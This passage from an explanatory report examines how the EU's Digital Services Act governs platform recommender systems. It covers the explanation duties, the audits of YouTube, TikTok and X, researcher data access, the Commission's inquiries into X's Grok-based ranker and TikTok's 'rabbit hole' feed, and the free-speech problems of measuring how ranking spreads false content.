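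| Risk assessment and mitigation (Articles 34 and 35) | The Commission, then the public | The platform's own account of the harm its design could do, and its remedies | A bank's own testing of its model |
| Independent audit (Article 37) | The Commission, then the public | An outside firm's opinion on whether the platform complies | Independent validation |
| Data access (Article 40) | Regulators and approved researchers | Records, and for regulators an explanation of how the ranking works | A bank examiner's access to records |

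### Who gets an explanation

Under Article 27, a platform must describe the "main parameters" of its ranking in plain language, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The Act does not define these terms precisely, leaving platforms to interpret them. According to *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025), TikTok took main parameters to mean "broad categories of signals", while YouTube and X left the term undefined.

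A platform can describe its parameters this way without disclosing any weights. When X cut the weight on replies, its description could have stayed the same, and an auditor with only that description would not have known about the change.

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies when a platform removes or demotes a post because it considers the post illegal or against its rules. The platform must send the poster a statement that gives the facts behind the decision, the law or rule in question, any use of automation and the ways to appeal. If a post ranks low only because a model predicts few replies, the poster has no right to a statement, because the platform hasn't demoted the post for breaking a law or rule.

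Under the Act, a platform must give an author its reasons for holding back a particular post, but it does not have to tell a reader why it promoted a false one to her. Someone who finds a false claim about a vaccine at the top of her feed can look up only the general description of the ranking.

Platforms also send their Article 17 statements to a public database. An auditor can count demotions there but can't read the posts to see how many were false. The figures may also be unreliable. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined the audit reports of nineteen large platforms and search engines and found significant problems in how auditors verified transparency practices.

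### Risks that platforms assess themselves

Articles 34 and 35 apply to a platform's design rather than its individual posts. According to *Explaining systemic risk* (Rijo, 2026), a platform must assess the risks from its service every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It must consider how its recommender contributes to them, take reasonable and effective measures against them, and keep the supporting documents for three years.

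The Act lists four kinds of risk: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic debate, elections and public security; and a group that includes harm to public health and to minors. False content is not a separate category. A fake cancer cure would fall under public health and a false polling date under elections, but an invented story about a film star might not fit any of the four.

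Banks also test their own models, but against repayment, which they can't redefine. A platform has much more freedom to choose what it measures and which parts of its service it covers. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X did not assess Grok, the chatbot built into its platform, in any of its three published annual reports. She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

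The reports have not improved much in the area closest to false content, which is threats to civic debate and elections. *The Digital Services Act*, an analysis by EPD and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, compared the first two rounds of reports and found "no meaningful evolution" in how platforms describe and address these threats.

### What the auditors tested

Article 37 requires each platform to hire an independent auditor every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first published audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors followed a standard derived from financial auditing, which relies on inspecting documents, interviewing staff, and watching and repeating procedures. These methods suit an accounting system that works the same way from month to month.

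For the rules on ranking, the auditors mostly had to check whether users could change how a platform ranks their feed. Solarova and colleagues and Chapman describe quite different approaches:

| Platform | How the auditor checked |
|---|---|
| YouTube | Compared the recommender's output before and after changing a user's options |
| Facebook and Instagram | Confirmed that the options existed and were easy to reach |
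| Pinterest | Read model documentation and code to see whether opting out of profiling affected the main parameters |
| Snapchat | Took a sample of recommenders and checked that the company had tested and approved them under its own policies |
| TikTok | Could not get enough evidence about changes to the recommenders during the year |
| X | Planned substantive tests but lacked the resources to carry them out |

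YouTube's auditor came closest to testing the ranker itself, but did not publish how much a user's choices changed the feed. Confidential versions of the reports may contain more detail. None of the published checks measured which posts the ranker placed higher, so an auditor could complete all of them without learning anything about false content.

TikTok's auditor, KPMG, wrote that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to the recommenders. Solarova and colleagues point out that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. A platform may therefore receive a better conclusion from an auditor that says less about what it could not check.

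A test equivalent to a bank's outcomes analysis would compare predicted reactions with real ones, then measure how the ranking affected posts labelled false. The Act does not rule out such tests, but its audit rules require only that evidence be relevant, sufficient and reliable, and auditors decide what that means.

### How X changed its auditor

Auditors of the risk assessments also mostly checked paperwork. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all nineteen first-round reports and found that auditors generally checked whether a platform had a documented process and had matched its risks with remedies. Only X received a negative opinion on these duties.

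X's auditor, FTI Consulting, found basic gaps in how the company had assessed the influence of its recommender, content moderation, advertising and use of data. FTI also criticised X's assessment of "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", a policy of leaving more borderline posts up but limiting their spread. X had counted the policy only as a safeguard, and FTI wanted it to consider also whether leaving those posts up could add to the risk.

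X declined to carry out the recommendations, citing the Commission's open investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then hired a different auditor, BDO, which gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. BDO was following guidance from an industry group, which says the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. In the first round of audits, auditors had already withheld opinions on these duties for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and the shopping site AliExpress. This practice leaves the public without an auditor's view of the platforms that regulators suspect most.

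It also makes overall figures hard to interpret. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports figures from KPMG, itself a DSA auditor. Positive opinions rose from 72% in the first year to 79% in the second, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. These shares and the share of positive opinions with comments add up to 100% in each year, so the figures appear to leave out withheld opinions.

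Suppose auditors had given 100 opinions in the first year and the same opinions in the second, except that they withheld five of the 11 negative ones. The negative share would have fallen to 6% and the positive share would have risen to 76%, even if no platform had changed anything. The real figures may reflect some improvement, but the percentages alone can't establish that.

The next round of audits, for 2025 to 2026, adds the EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, a set of voluntary commitments, according to Compact (2026). X left an earlier version of the code in 2023. The new reports came out in late 2026, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) introduces a searchable library of them. Checking that a company kept a commitment wouldn't show how its ranker treats false posts unless the auditor measured that directly.

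### What researchers can ask for

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. Under the first, a platform must let qualified researchers use data that is already public, such as posts and their like counts. The Commission's decision to fine X €120 million in December 2025 shows how little access this can give researchers in practice. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes the decision, which a committee of the US House of Representatives released.

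X approved no applications before 26 January 2024, and by May 2024 it had rejected 95.8% of them. It rejected some only because the applicants were based outside the EU, even though their projects concerned risks inside it. Successful applicants could collect a million posts a month for six months. At that rate, Li and Gao would have needed more than three years to gather their 40.3 million election posts. X also banned automated collection from its pages, although the Commission considered such collection necessary for research into the recommender.

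The second route covers data that is not public. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* reports that detailed rules have governed how approved researchers can get this data from the largest platforms since 29 October 2025. The eucrim entry *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA* describes a new portal that connects researchers, platforms and national regulators. Researchers apply to the regulator in the country where the platform is established, which for Meta, TikTok and X is Ireland.

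Access to platform data for researchers is the most promising route for auditing false content. Researchers could request a random sample of feeds, with the stored predictions and the weights used to rank them. They would have to show that the project concerns a systemic risk in the EU, and the platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

It is too early to judge how well the route works. Corsi, Wang and colleagues, Guess and colleagues, and Bagchi and colleagues all used data from before the new rules took effect. Access to public data was also still in dispute when the rules took effect. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had not met their duty to give researchers this access.

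### The open inquiry into X's ranker

The Commission fined X over its blue checkmarks, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to public data. It mentioned ranking only in passing, when it noted that paying subscribers' replies get more visibility and that more expensive subscriptions get a bigger boost. X had to submit a plan for its archive and researcher access, according to eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. The Commission accepted an action plan on 15 July 2026.

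The European Commission has been investigating separately, since December 2023, how X manages the risks from its recommender. In January 2026, the Commission announced that it was extending the inquiry (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The inquiry now includes X's switch to a recommender based on Grok, according to Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026). The Commission's log of enforcement actions, last updated on 6 November 2026, lists no finding on the recommender.

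X has replaced the ranker it used when the inquiry began nearly three years ago. Investigators can recalculate the old ranker's scores only if X kept the model and a record of what it ranked.

The Commission has ordered X to keep its records about its algorithms and the spread of illegal content until the end of 2026, according to the news report *Elon Musk’s X to open source new algorithm in seven days*. If the records include the date each ranking change took effect, investigators will have information that Bagchi and colleagues lacked for most of Facebook's emergency measures.

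### The case against TikTok's feed

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's For You feed breaches the Act. The case concerns mental health and body image, not false content. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" in which the more users interact with videos about sadness or weight, for example, the more such videos the feed recommends.

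Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials described the accusation as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. Investigators used TikTok's internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. One official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

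That is plausible for this kind of harm, because an investigator can watch a few videos about weight loss and count how many more follow, without knowing why the model chose them. A test for false content would need fact-checked posts and could need a larger sample. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. TikTok can examine and challenge the evidence, but outside researchers can't repeat the tests.

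TikTok had identified some of these risks itself. Its 2025 risk report acknowledges that repeated exposure to similar videos can harm users, according to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026). But TikTok gave a single rating to a group of risks that also included extended use and comparing oneself with others. It rated the group medium-high before its safeguards and medium after.

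The lower rating was based partly on the number of videos TikTok had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But TikTok's main safeguard against repetition works on videos that don't break the rules. As Isola points out, the number of removals doesn't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. A platform could make the same mistake with false content by counting the posts its fact-checkers caught instead of measuring how far the ranker spread the others.

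The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to preferences that users state explicitly, move away from basing recommendations on viewing time, and make its controls easier to use. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*) and said it gives users direct control over what they see. It can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of annual revenue.

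If TikTok made these changes, an auditor would have to check both layers of the ranker. The auditor could easily verify in the formula that the weight on predicted viewing time had been lowered. But the model could still use a person's viewing history to predict likes or comments, so viewing time could still affect the ranking even if its weight were zero. To measure this effect, the auditor could remove the viewing history from a sample of requests and see how the recommendations changed.

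The effect on false content is hard to predict. Sensational falsehoods that hold people's attention might spread less, but a user who says she wants health videos could get more false cures along with good advice. Similarly, the Commission's proposed KIDS Act would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children, but a feed could drop those signals altogether and still spread falsehoods.

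Another inquiry into TikTok is closer to false content. The Commission opened it in December 2024, after Romania's presidential election, and it was still running a year later, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission has since issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok, but they concern addictive design, minors' accounts and rabbit holes, not elections.

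### Can a state audit a feed without judging what is true?

Most false posts are legal. If a regulator could fine a platform for spreading them, the state would have to decide which posts were false. Officials can be wrong, especially early in an epidemic when the evidence is changing, and governments may be tempted to treat criticism as misinformation. A platform facing a large fine would also have a reason to demote anything doubtful, including posts that turn out to be true.

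Platforms have raised this objection to investigations of their algorithms. When Paris prosecutors began investigating X in 2025 over suspected algorithmic bias and data extraction, the company called it a "politically-motivated criminal investigation" that threatened its users' free speech. American officials have also pressed the EU to scale back enforcement. The objection may be valid even though X has an interest in avoiding scrutiny.

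The Act offers some protection by requiring platforms to assess risks to freedom of expression, among other risks, and to consider how their remedies affect fundamental rights. Rijo notes that excessive removal itself counts as a risk. These safeguards help only if somebody measures wrongly demoted posts as carefully as the false posts that platforms miss.

A common reply is that regulators can audit a feed's design without judging its content. For example, an auditor can check whether the live weights match the published ones, whether a user's controls work, and how strongly the formula rewards reshares. Officials made a version of this argument about TikTok when they stressed that the case was not about removing videos.

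The reply works for those checks, but the auditor would still need labelled posts to show that rewarding reshares helps false ones. Even in the TikTok case, investigators had to judge whether repeated videos about sadness or body image were harmful, though they did not have to decide whether the videos were true.

A regulator could require a platform to supply a random sample of posts and their reach on both a ranked and a chronological feed, then have several independent groups of fact-checkers label the posts. Suppose one group finds that false posts make up 2.6% of the ranked feed and 2% of the chronological feed, while a stricter group finds 1.3% and 1%. Both groups find that the share of false posts is 30% larger in the ranked feed, even though they disagree about how many posts are false. If they disagreed about whether ranking raises or lowers that share, the regulator would have a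 weak basis for a penalty.

This arrangement keeps officials from choosing the labels, but it doesn't remove all pressure on speech. The regulator would still choose which groups to trust, and a platform might demote disputed posts to improve its figures. Publishing each label with the reasons for it would at least let others challenge it. Requiring the measurement would also be safer than setting a legal limit on false posts.

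American law makes even this harder. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a feed that a platform curates by its own content standards as expression protected by the First Amendment. It left open whether that protection extends to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. That year, a federal appeals court ruled against a California law that made platforms report how they define and handle disinformation, among other categories of content. A requirement to disclose ranking weights might have a better chance in court, since a platform could comply without defining disinformation. But an auditor could not tell from the weights which posts were false.

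Britain's Online Safety Act applies to ranking mainly through its rules on illegal content and children's feeds. Under a code from Ofcom, the regulator, some riskier services should collect safety data when they test changes to a recommender, to see whether a change would expose users to more illegal content. Platforms already run such tests to measure engagement. With a sample of independently labelled posts, they could use the same tests to measure whether a new weight increases the spread of false posts.
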